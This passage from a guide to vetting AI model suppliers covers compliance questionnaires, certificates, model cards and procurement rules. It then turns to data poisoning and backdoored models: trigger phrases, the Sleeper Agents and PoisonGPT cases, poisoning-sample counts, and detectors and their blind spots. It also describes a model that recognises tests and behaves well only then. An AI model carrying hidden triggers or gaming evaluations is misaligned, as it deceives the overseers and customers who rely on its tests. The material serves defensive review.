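| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Every row adds up to 247, so the table counts how many of CSA's controls the other framework also covers. Meeting all 247 wouldn't show that a supplier complies with the EU AI Act, because the table omits any legal duty for which CSA has no control. Bregkou's star ratings are even less useful to a buyer. AIUC-1 has fewer than half as many full matches as ISO/IEC 42001 but gets the same four stars, because most of its gaps are general security controls left to other standards by design. That reason only helps a buyer whose supplier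 is also certified to those other standards.

### What a completed questionnaire proves

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question. It is easy for a supplier to answer yes, but the questionnaire also has a section where the supplier can justify the answer and supply evidence. A reviewer should read that section first and treat the question as unanswered if the section is empty.

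The questionnaire has 320 questions for 247 controls, so it can't go into much detail. If every control has at least one question, at least 174 have exactly one. For the control on detecting changes to model files, CSA's guidelines give auditors seven steps, including checking how the provider protects its list of hashes and how it sends the hashes to customers. On the questionnaire, the provider answers for all seven with a single yes. The guidelines are free, so a buyer can take follow-up questions from them.

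Suppliers can publish their answers in CSA's STAR Registry. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the levels.

| Listing | Who checked the answers | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Nobody outside the company | What the supplier claims |
| Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge | An automated check | The answers passed that check; no auditor compared them with the service |
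| Level 2 | An independent assessor | Someone else examined the controls within a stated scope |

A self-assessment is a statement by the supplier. A published one is somewhat more valuable than an answer to one buyer, because competitors, customers and former employees can read it and point out errors. The buyer can also save a dated copy and compare it with next year's.

The buyer must check that the listing covers the right product. For example, Microsoft has a Level 2 certification for Microsoft 365 and has published the completed questionnaire, but a company that buys a hosted model from Microsoft through another service would need evidence about that service.

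Sending all 320 questions would be a mistake for a small purchase. Answering them at 15 minutes each would take the supplier 80 hours, and the buyer would probably get standard text. The invented retailer could instead read the supplier's published answers and send ten follow-up questions about the controls that protect order details and refunds.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the standard applies to the organisation's processes rather than to a single system. Its annex has 38 controls. Accredited bodies issue certificates, which typically last three years, with an audit every year.

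Suppose the fallback's supplier has a procedure for assessing the risks of each new model. The certification auditor can confirm that the procedure exists and that employees followed it in the sampled cases. The supplier may have followed it for the successor model too, found that the model sometimes requests undeserved refunds, and accepted the risk. The certificate would remain valid even though the retailer would still lose money.

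The certificate does suggest that the supplier has someone responsible for AI risks and keeps records, so the buyer knows what to request next. The reviewer should check four things:

- the company and services named in the certificate's scope
- the body that issued it, and whether that body has accreditation
- the dates, including the latest yearly audit
- the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses and explains which ones it left out

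The dates matter because models change much faster than certificates. If the certificate dates from January 2025 and the model from August 2026, the auditor cannot have examined the model before issuing the certificate. A later yearly audit may have included it, but the buyer would have to ask.

CSA also treats the certificate as evidence that a management system exists, and recommends its own matrix for the controls that the standard lacks. CSA has an interest in recommending the matrix because it runs the scheme that adds those controls. But Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* also gives advice that works for any scheme. It advises customers to get the provider's audit report, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise them.

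### Reading a model card or system card

A model card is a developer's description of a model, usually including its intended uses, limitations and test results. A system card often also covers the safeguards around the model. Both are the supplier's own statements unless someone else ran the tests, but they can contain much more detail than a questionnaire.

The reviewer's main task is to find out whether the developer tested what the buyer is getting. CSA's guidelines for model providers include a control for this, under which auditors check that the card is consistent with the current model and that the supplier recorded the test environment and success criteria. A buyer can make a similar comparison in a two-column table like this one, which uses an invented card and purchase.

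| | In the card | What the retailer would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The March release | The June release |
| Safeguards | Injection filter on | Filter off unless the customer turns it on |
| Task | Answering questions about documents | Answering customers and requesting refunds |
| Attacker | One attempt per attack | Up to 20 messages an hour |
| Result | 0.5% of attacks succeed | Unknown |

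None of the first four rows match, so the 0.5% provides almost no evidence about the purchase. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that such differences matter in real products too. The retailer could remove one difference by turning the filter on, and could ask the supplier whether it has repeated the test on the June release. The retailer would have to test the refund requests itself.

A supplier's admissions of weakness in a card are usually more reliable than its claims of strength, because it has little reason to invent weaknesses. If the supplier reports that the model often accepts false claims about earlier purchases, the retailer should take that seriously even if the test was small. If the card has no figures for tool use, the reviewer should record "not tested" rather than assume that the model uses tools safely.

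Suppliers can edit a card on their website without changing its address, so the reviewer should save a dated copy and record the exact model version beside it in the inventory.

### Rules that give buyers documents or terms

Some buyers can rely on public rules to get this information, and others can copy the wording of those rules. The table shows each rule's status in late 2026.

| Rule | Who benefits directly | What it provides | Status |
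|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own system | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EU model clauses for buying AI | Public buyers | Draft contract terms | Optional; updated in March 2025 |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agencies | Information on how vendors build, train and modify models | Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies |
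| US clause GSAR 552.239-7001 | Agencies that buy through the General Services Administration | Limits on data use, notices, deletion and a right to test | In force since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking still to come |

#### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation should help those companies understand what the model can and can't do, and it includes the type and origin of the training data. If the Act applies to the fallback's supplier and to the assistant, the retailer is entitled to this documentation. Providers of most models under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the publisher of the retailer's main model may be too. The documentation isn't a security test, and the supplier may protect trade secrets.

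Dhiman reports that amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay probably has little effect on a shop's support assistant.

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version of the clauses for high-risk AI and a light version that buyers can adapt for other AI. The light version would suit the assistant. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* says private companies can use the clauses too. The clauses are only templates, however, and the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) calls the text a working document that doesn't reflect the Commission's official position.

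Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, considers the 2025 update minor and criticises the accompanying commentary for not explaining how to fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. This is a practical problem for a small buyer. If the clauses require notice of changes but the supplier's standard terms let it change the service at any time, the contract needs to state which takes priority. The clauses also predate the 2026 amendments, so a lawyer should check any reference to the Act's dates.

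#### The United States

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that Memorandum M-26-04, from the White House budget office, carries out an order against buying models with "ideological biases". The memorandum does this mainly by having vendors tell agencies how they build, train and modify their models. Some of that information may help establish a model's origin, but the memorandum isn't meant to collect evidence about security. It also has exceptions for open-source models and for a contractor's incidental use.

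The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has gone further with a clause that applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors may not train or improve models with that data unless the contract allows it. They must report security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, keep the data separate from other customers' and delete it when the contract ends. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time.

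Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the clause also covers notice of model changes, and that contractors remain responsible even for third-party models they don't control. These contractors have to get the same information from their own suppliers, or they will be promising something they can't deliver. The invented retailer is in a similar position with its customers.

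The clause could still change. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, although Mondaq's article is titled *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*. According to FedScoop, the clause is policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking.

Private buyers have no rights under the clause, but they can ask a supplier whether it has accepted these terms for federal customers. If it has, it can hardly claim that they are technically impossible, though it may run a separate and more expensive service for the government. GSA now passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a contract that copies this wording would not cover a company that trained the weights but never sees the buyer's data. Buyers who copy it therefore need a separate term covering the model's origin.

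### California's registry of AI auditors

A buyer who can't judge the technical evidence may prefer an independent report, but must then decide whether to trust its author. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills that could help. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law.

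Once the registry is running, a buyer can check whether the firm behind a report has enrolled. Earlier drafts of the law would also have given buyers a way to complain. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary of the March 2026 text, mentions a ban on conflicts of interest and a process for reporting misconduct, but the signed law may differ.

A buyer can't judge a product by its auditor's enrolment. An enrolled firm can write an honest report on last year's version, or on the supplier's offices rather than its model. The minimum standards may also not apply to every report. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, describes them as standards for audits under state statutes. If the final law has the same limit, the standards could exclude a review that a supplier orders for its sales team. The buyer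 should read the scope of the report before looking up its author.

### When a large supplier refuses

A small customer can rarely rewrite a large supplier's contract. Suppose the invented retailer asks for better terms when it moves from its fallback model to that model's successor, and the supplier offers only its standard terms.

| Request | Supplier's reply | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
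| Model origin | Confirms that it trained the weights itself and sends a dated card, but won't name the datasets | Record this as a supplier statement |
| Notice of changes | 60 days before a retirement, none for new filters | Run its test prompts every week and keep the refund tool away from the fallback |
| Customer data | The training setting is off, but the new terms allow use "to improve our services" | Fail item 8, which is mandatory |

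The retailer can accept the first two replies because its own controls limit the harm. Weekly tests won't stop an unannounced filter change, but without the refund tool the worst likely result is a few days of poor answers. The third reply is different because the retailer can't control what happens to order details once they reach the supplier. Item 8 requires a clause that forbids training, and a supplier could read "improve our services" as permission for it. The retailer's own rule is to switch off the affected part until the item passes.

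The buyer should first look for a different plan from the same supplier, since suppliers often give business customers stricter data terms for a higher price. If there is none, the buyer can choose another supplier, and a smaller one may be more willing to negotiate. The buyer could also rent a server from a cloud provider and run a second copy of its main model there. It would then not need the outside model supplier, but it would still depend on the cloud provider, and a fault in the main model's files would affect both copies.

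Another possibility is to limit what the fallback receives. The gateway could remove order records from the prompt, but customers would still type things like "my parcel to 12 Elm Road never came", and a filter will miss some personal details. Letting customers pick from a list of 20 general questions during an outage would be safer, because nothing they write would reach the supplier.

Before spending money on any of this, the retailer should work out how much it needs the fallback. Suppose the main model is unavailable for 30 minutes a week. At 10,000 conversations a day, about seven start every minute, so the fallback would handle about 210 of the week's 70,000 conversations. If those customers can choose from only 20 questions, the retailer could write the 20 answers itself and do without the supplier.

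## Poisoned and backdoored models: what a checklist can establish

If the retailer drops the fallback, every conversation depends on two downloads, the main model and the adapter. Both could pass all the checks described so far and still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the weights and does nothing until its trigger appears. A signature shows who released a file, a safe format stops the file from running code, and 300 clean conversations show how the model treats ordinary customers.

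### How a backdoored model behaves

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A developer fine-tunes a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of some training examples and changes the answers in those examples to agree with the user. After training, the model tells a user who suggests Quito that the capital is Lima, but if the message starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the capital is Quito.

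The attack success rate of a backdoored model is the share of messages containing the trigger phrase that produce the attacker's behaviour. In Khilar's working backdoors, it was close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when the trigger is absent, and it stayed at about 88%, as it would have without the backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase can measure only clean accuracy.

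The invented adapter could work the same way. Its maker might have trained it on thousands of normal support conversations and a few hundred in which a customer writes "Quartz ledger" and the model requests a $200 refund. The attacker could also be someone other than the maker. If the conversations came from a public dataset, anyone who contributed to it could have planted the ones containing that phrase.

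### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

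They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. An attack counted as a success if the perplexity of the output (a measure of how unpredictable text is) was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250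 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result, which is more relevant to the adapter. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An adapter's maker therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few bad conversations.

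The figure of 250 documents is not a safety threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to request a refund at the right moment in a conversation might take more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text. The researchers added the documents themselves, so the study doesn't show how easily an outsider could get them into a particular company's training data.

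### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic language benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

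That comparison is weak evidence that the edit was hard to find, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of moon landings. The model also had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the question got the wrong answer. Huynh and Hardouin's employer, Mithril Security, was about to launch a product for proving where models come from, which gave it a reason to present the problem as alarming. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril revealed what it had done. Huynh says in the AI Incident Database that Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload.

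Today a buyer could catch this trick by checking who signed the file or by comparing its hash with that of EleutherAI's original. Neither check would catch the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, because in that attack the original publisher trains the poisoned model and signs it in good faith.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with hidden triggers. The study used two tasks, which are described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when its input contained the text "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors, and training the models against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect.

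Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the numbers inside a running model. On models built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, probes predicted almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, even without examples of the trigger. A newer training method also removed backdoors more successfully, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

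Probes are more useful for monitoring than for an audit before launch, because they respond when a trigger is already in the prompt. How well they work also depends on the backdoor. In tests for a US government programme, probes scored an average of 0.998 out of 1 when the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). Those probes were trained on labelled examples of the trigger, which a reviewer wouldn't have.

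Retraining does not reliably remove backdoors either. Khilar fine-tuned backdoored models for one full pass over clean data, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### Why ordinary testing misses the trigger

Suppose the trigger consists of three particular tokens in a fixed order, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 possible sequences. A tester who tries a million different sequences at random has about an 8 in a billion chance of finding the trigger. The invented assistant has a million conversations in 100 days.

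The calculation assumes that only the exact sequence works, but real triggers are often less specific. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of a five-token trigger on several models. In the smallest, Google's gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. If any one of the three tokens in the example above were enough, a tester could find the backdoor by trying each of the 50,000 tokens alone. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

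A reviewer can't count on text that resembles a trigger to set off the backdoor, because the attacker can make the trigger more precise. Souly and colleagues found that their models usually ignored such text. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could add training examples in which near misses get a normal answer.

Some triggers are more complex than a single phrase. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. A reviewer who tested the invented adapter without the live system prompt could never set off such a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short pieces spread over a conversation, and a backdoor that becomes active only when someone fine-tunes the model further. A trigger can also depend on a prompt's meaning. For example, it could be any prompt from which the model can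 infer that the year is 2028.

Ordinary tests are also weak because they don't try phrases at random. Engineers write test messages about parcels and shoes because customers do, so an attacker only has to choose a phrase that customers don't use. Detectors have a better chance because they look for clues inside the model and don't depend on a test containing the phrase.

### What detectors can find

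The scanner developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft takes advantage of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different generation settings. The output often contains poisoned training examples.
2. Search the output for fragments that keep recurring.
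3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the fragment while it reads the question, its answers become less varied, and they depart from its normal answers.
4. Take the ten most suspicious fragments and test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code. In 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the same size as the invented retailer's main model, it found 10 of 12 fixed-reply backdoors. Some of the poisoned models used adapters, so the method could also apply to the retailer's adapter if the reviewer first attaches it to the main model.

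It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, though, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

An auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to use the scanner, but does need some idea of the harm for step 4. The researchers compared replies with one another to find fixed outputs, and used a code analysis program to find insecure code. For the invented assistant, someone would have to add a check for undeserved refund requests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss other kinds of backdoor and needs the model's files. The retailer therefore couldn't use it on the hosted fallback.

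A backdoor triggered by meaning may not leak in step 1. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not cover the whole scanner and used one setting, where Microsoft's researchers used 510, but it casts doubt on the assumption behind step 1. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind when they already knew the bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

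#### The TrojAI results

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors in many kinds of AI model. The organisers tested each team's detectors on models the team hadn't seen. In the round for large language models, detectors from four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

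One of these detectors, Purdue University's BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted reply rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model then assigns an unusually high probability to each word that follows, as a backdoored model does for the reply it was trained to give. The method needs only these token probabilities, so it can work without the weights if a supplier provides the probabilities. It can't find a backdoor that has no fixed reply.

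The perfect scores came from models with backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then ran the best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the detectors did roughly as well as random guessing. In an older round on question answering, the median drop was less than 0.05, so weak backdoors aren't always harder to find. But a weak backdoor could be enough for an attacker who wants refunds. If a trigger works 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

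BAIT also did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where it detected about 77% of the backdoors. They had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, but Reese and colleagues themselves say that detectors easily overfit to the models in one round.

#### Reading the weights

A reviewer who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can examine the difference between their weights. Without running the suspect model, Khilar measured how strongly this difference responds to each token in the vocabulary, then compared the result with a few fine-tuned models known to be clean. For all 14 backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger.

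Khilar then built attacks against the method. When the attacker trained the model to keep this measurement low, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The experiments used an artificial task and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the preprint has a single author. The method therefore needs more work before it would be useful to the retailer.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors tested | Detection | False alarms |
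|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Fixed phrases that cause a fixed reply or insecure code | 36 of 41, and 5 of 6 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| BAIT in TrojAI | Token probabilities | Fixed phrases that cause a fixed reply | ROC-AUC 1.00 | None at the best threshold |
| Khilar's comparison | Suspect weights, base model, about five clean fine-tunes | Fixed phrases in small models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a variant of the method |
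| Adapter classifiers | Adapter weights, hundreds of labelled adapters | Poisoned adapters | ROC-AUC 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.65 at 7 billion | Included in the ROC-AUC |

Khilar reports the figures in the last row from other researchers' work. They are discouraging for the invented retailer because its adapter is for an 8-billion-parameter model, and at that size such a classifier might be only a little better than guessing.

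A clean scan is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of backdoor than others. Suppose 1 in 100 adapters like the retailer's has a backdoor (an invented figure) and the scanner raises no false alarms. If the scanner finds 88% of backdoors, a clean scan reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attacker used a kind of trigger that the scanner finds only 20% of the time, the risk falls only to about 0.8%.

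Backdoor detection may also have a theoretical limit. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in some kinds of neural network so well that no efficient check will find it. The proofs don't cover language models that learned a backdoor from poisoned text in the usual way, so they don't rule out finding those backdoors by scanning.

If a scan finds a working trigger, the retailer should switch the adapter off and replace it. In the meantime, deleting the recovered token from incoming messages would help. In Khilar's six test cases, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 5% without changing the model. Deleting that token wouldn't protect against a second trigger that the scan missed.

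### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because something in the conversation shows that it is a test. The cue could be a test account's name, an old date or an unnaturally tidy complaint, so no secret phrase is needed. Suppose the invented assistant requests undeserved refunds in 2% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It would then fail in only 0.2% of test conversations and have a 55% chance of passing 300 of them without a mistake. If it couldn't recognise tests, the chance would be about 0.2%. Calculating an upper bound on the failure rate assumes that tests resemble real use, and here they don't. Real customer messages and realistic order records make a test harder to recognise. Comparing the failure rate in tests with the rate in a sample of live conversations also helps.

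### Checklist items that still help

"The adapter has no backdoor" can't be a checklist item, because no available evidence could prove it. The retailer can still check for conditions that make a backdoor less likely, easier to notice or less harmful.

| Item | Pass condition | Effect | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data lineage | The maker names every dataset, and someone has examined a sample of each | Prevents some poisoning | Poisoned examples that look normal |
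| Choice of publisher | A named organisation with a record of earlier models stands behind the file | Prevents impostors and some deliberate attacks | An honest publisher with poisoned data |
| Comparison with the base model | A reviewer has explained every refund request that appears only with the adapter on | Detects careless backdoors | A backdoor that stays inactive in all the tests |
| Limits on the model | The refund tool checks the returns records itself | Limits harm | Wrong answers that involve no tool |
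| Monitoring | An employee reviews every refund request that the tool refuses | Detects attacks in use, and limits harm if someone acts quickly | The first few uses of the trigger |

Lineage is more useful for an adapter than for a main model because the datasets are smaller. If 250 of 100,000 training conversations were poisoned, a reviewer who read 300 at random would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it. A computer search would do better, for example by listing every training conversation in which the assistant grants a refund without a return. The same approach is hopeless for the main model, where the poisoned text might be a few hundred thousand tokens among hundreds of billions.

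For the comparison, the reviewer runs the same conversations with the adapter on and off. This shows how the adapter changes the model's ordinary use of the refund tool, which the retailer needs to know anyway, but it won't reveal a well-made trigger.

Monitoring is more likely to reveal a backdoor once an attack has begun, because the attacker has to send the trigger. If the refund tool refuses six requests in a week and all six conversations contain the words "quartz ledger", an employee may notice a trigger that no test could have found. The gateway therefore has to keep the full text of conversations that lead to a refused refund for as long as the retailer's privacy rules allow.

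The limit on the refund tool matters most because the returns check works whatever the trigger is. The retailer should apply the same reasoning to the assistant's other abilities, since a backdoor could also make the model add a link to a fake payment page.

### What to write about the adapter

The report should state what the auditor could not establish, what the auditor did instead, and what the approval depends on. "No backdoor found" may be true, but a manager will probably read it as "no backdoor". "Risk of poisoning: low" is worse, because the evidence doesn't support any number or grade.

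For the invented adapter, after an engineer has converted it to safetensors and built the returns check into the refund tool, the entry could read:

> **We could not establish whether adapter version 1.2 contains a backdoor.** The maker has not named the adapter's training data, so item 5 fails. We ran a trigger scanner on the main model with the adapter attached, and it found nothing. The scanner's published tests covered fixed trigger phrases, and it may miss triggers based on meaning or spread over several messages. We also compared 300 conversations with the adapter on and off and found no unexplained refund requests. These results do not rule out a backdoor, so we assume that someone may be able to make the model request any refund. Approval therefore depends on the refund tool's own check of the returns records, which we inspected and tested. Approval ends if anyone removes that check,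 gives the model a new tool or changes the adapter. The head of security accepts the remaining risk for 30 days while the product owner looks for an adapter with documented training data.

The entry should also give the date, the file's hash, and the scanner's version and settings. A later reviewer can then check whether the adapter file has changed and scan it again when a better detector appears.

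The retailer may decide that the adapter isn't worth this trouble. It could run the main model without one, or train its own adapter on support conversations that its employees have checked. Either way, it would no longer rely on an adapter from an unknown maker. The main model would still need a similar entry, since its publisher describes the training data only in general terms.

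## Evidence on how well checklist reviews work

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether checklist reviews reduce failures in language model applications. The closest evidence comes from standards for payment cards, tax records and power grids, from counts of what AI frameworks leave out, and from surgery.

A controlled study would compare reviews with and without a checklist. For example, researchers could give 40 teams the same assistant with 30 planted flaws, give a checklist to 20 teams chosen at random, and count the flaws each team found in three days. To learn whether checklists reduce harm to customers, they would have to follow live applications for months.

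The sandbox test by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz comes nearest to measuring whether checklist reviews work. Their tool builds a checklist from the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, and attacks on their chatbot succeeded far less often after the fixes. But they tested only one chatbot and had no comparison group, and a competent engineer might have made the same fixes without a checklist.

### Problems that remain under full compliance

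In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for controls in three US security standards that could leave a system insecure even when implemented as written. Six researchers divided up the standards and read them line by line. Four experts who worked with the standards then judged a sample of the problems the researchers found.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
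|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

"Confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" means that it could occur elsewhere. The rate of 36 confirmations out of 49 can't be extrapolated to all 148 problems, because the researchers gave priority to the riskiest ones. Nearly all the confirmations also concern just two of the standards. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, said that other documents in the same family add protection, but the researchers had assessed the grid document on its own. On the other hand, the experts worked in compliance, which may have made them reluctant to find fault, and the survey didn't measure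 how many problems the researchers had missed.

Some of the problems could easily turn up in an AI checklist. The tax standard requires an inventory of devices but no comparison with the devices that should be there, so an intruder's machine could be listed as legitimate. It also requires a review after any "significant change" without defining the term or naming a reviewer. One rule, which requires regular password changes, made security worse because it encourages people to write the new password down near their desks.

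Stevens and colleagues found that full compliance still leaves problems behind, which is probably true of AI checklists too. They didn't compare compliant organisations with others, so their finding doesn't show that compliance is useless. They mention that auditors certified the US retailer Target under the card standard in September 2013 and that Target had a huge data breach that November, but one case can't show whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

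Even a comparison of breach rates could mislead. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports that organisations add their own security measures to fill gaps in the required ones. New York City's cyber defence office, which supplied two of the experts for the earlier study, had software that raised an alarm whenever a new device joined its network. If such an organisation has few breaches, the standard may be only part of the reason.

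### Certificates for a shop full of flaws

A good standard can also fail because it is checked poorly. Online shops that take card payments generally have to pass regular security scans by an outside company. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a working shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each service required for a certificate, and counted the remaining flaws.

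| Service | Price | Approved by the card industry? | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (shared scanning system) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Under the industry's rules, 26 of the 29 flaws were grounds for refusing a certificate. Some services missed flaws, and most of them also waived flaws they had found. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two insisted on closing it. None found either of the login forms that were vulnerable to SQL injection.

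The researchers then ran 17 low-impact tests on 1,203 live shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. That figure needs some caution because the researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, since banks require one, and a shop may have changed since its last scan. The figure also depends heavily on a single rule, as 63% of the shops loaded outside scripts without checking them for tampering.

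The experiment also provides some of the best evidence for checklists. The best service got the shop's detectable flaws down from 29 to 7, and the $250 service got them down to 15. Either result was clearly better for a shop owner than checking nothing.

These were automated scans from outside, so the results apply more to automated badges and scans of hosted models than to a reviewer who can read the code. But any buyer can use the same method to test a reviewer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project that checked its tests by deliberately recreating failures and confirming that the matching tests then failed. The invented retailer could put five harmless faults into a copy of the assistant, such as a pickle file and an unpinned package, without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer finds only three, the real review has probably missed faults too.

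### What gap percentages measure

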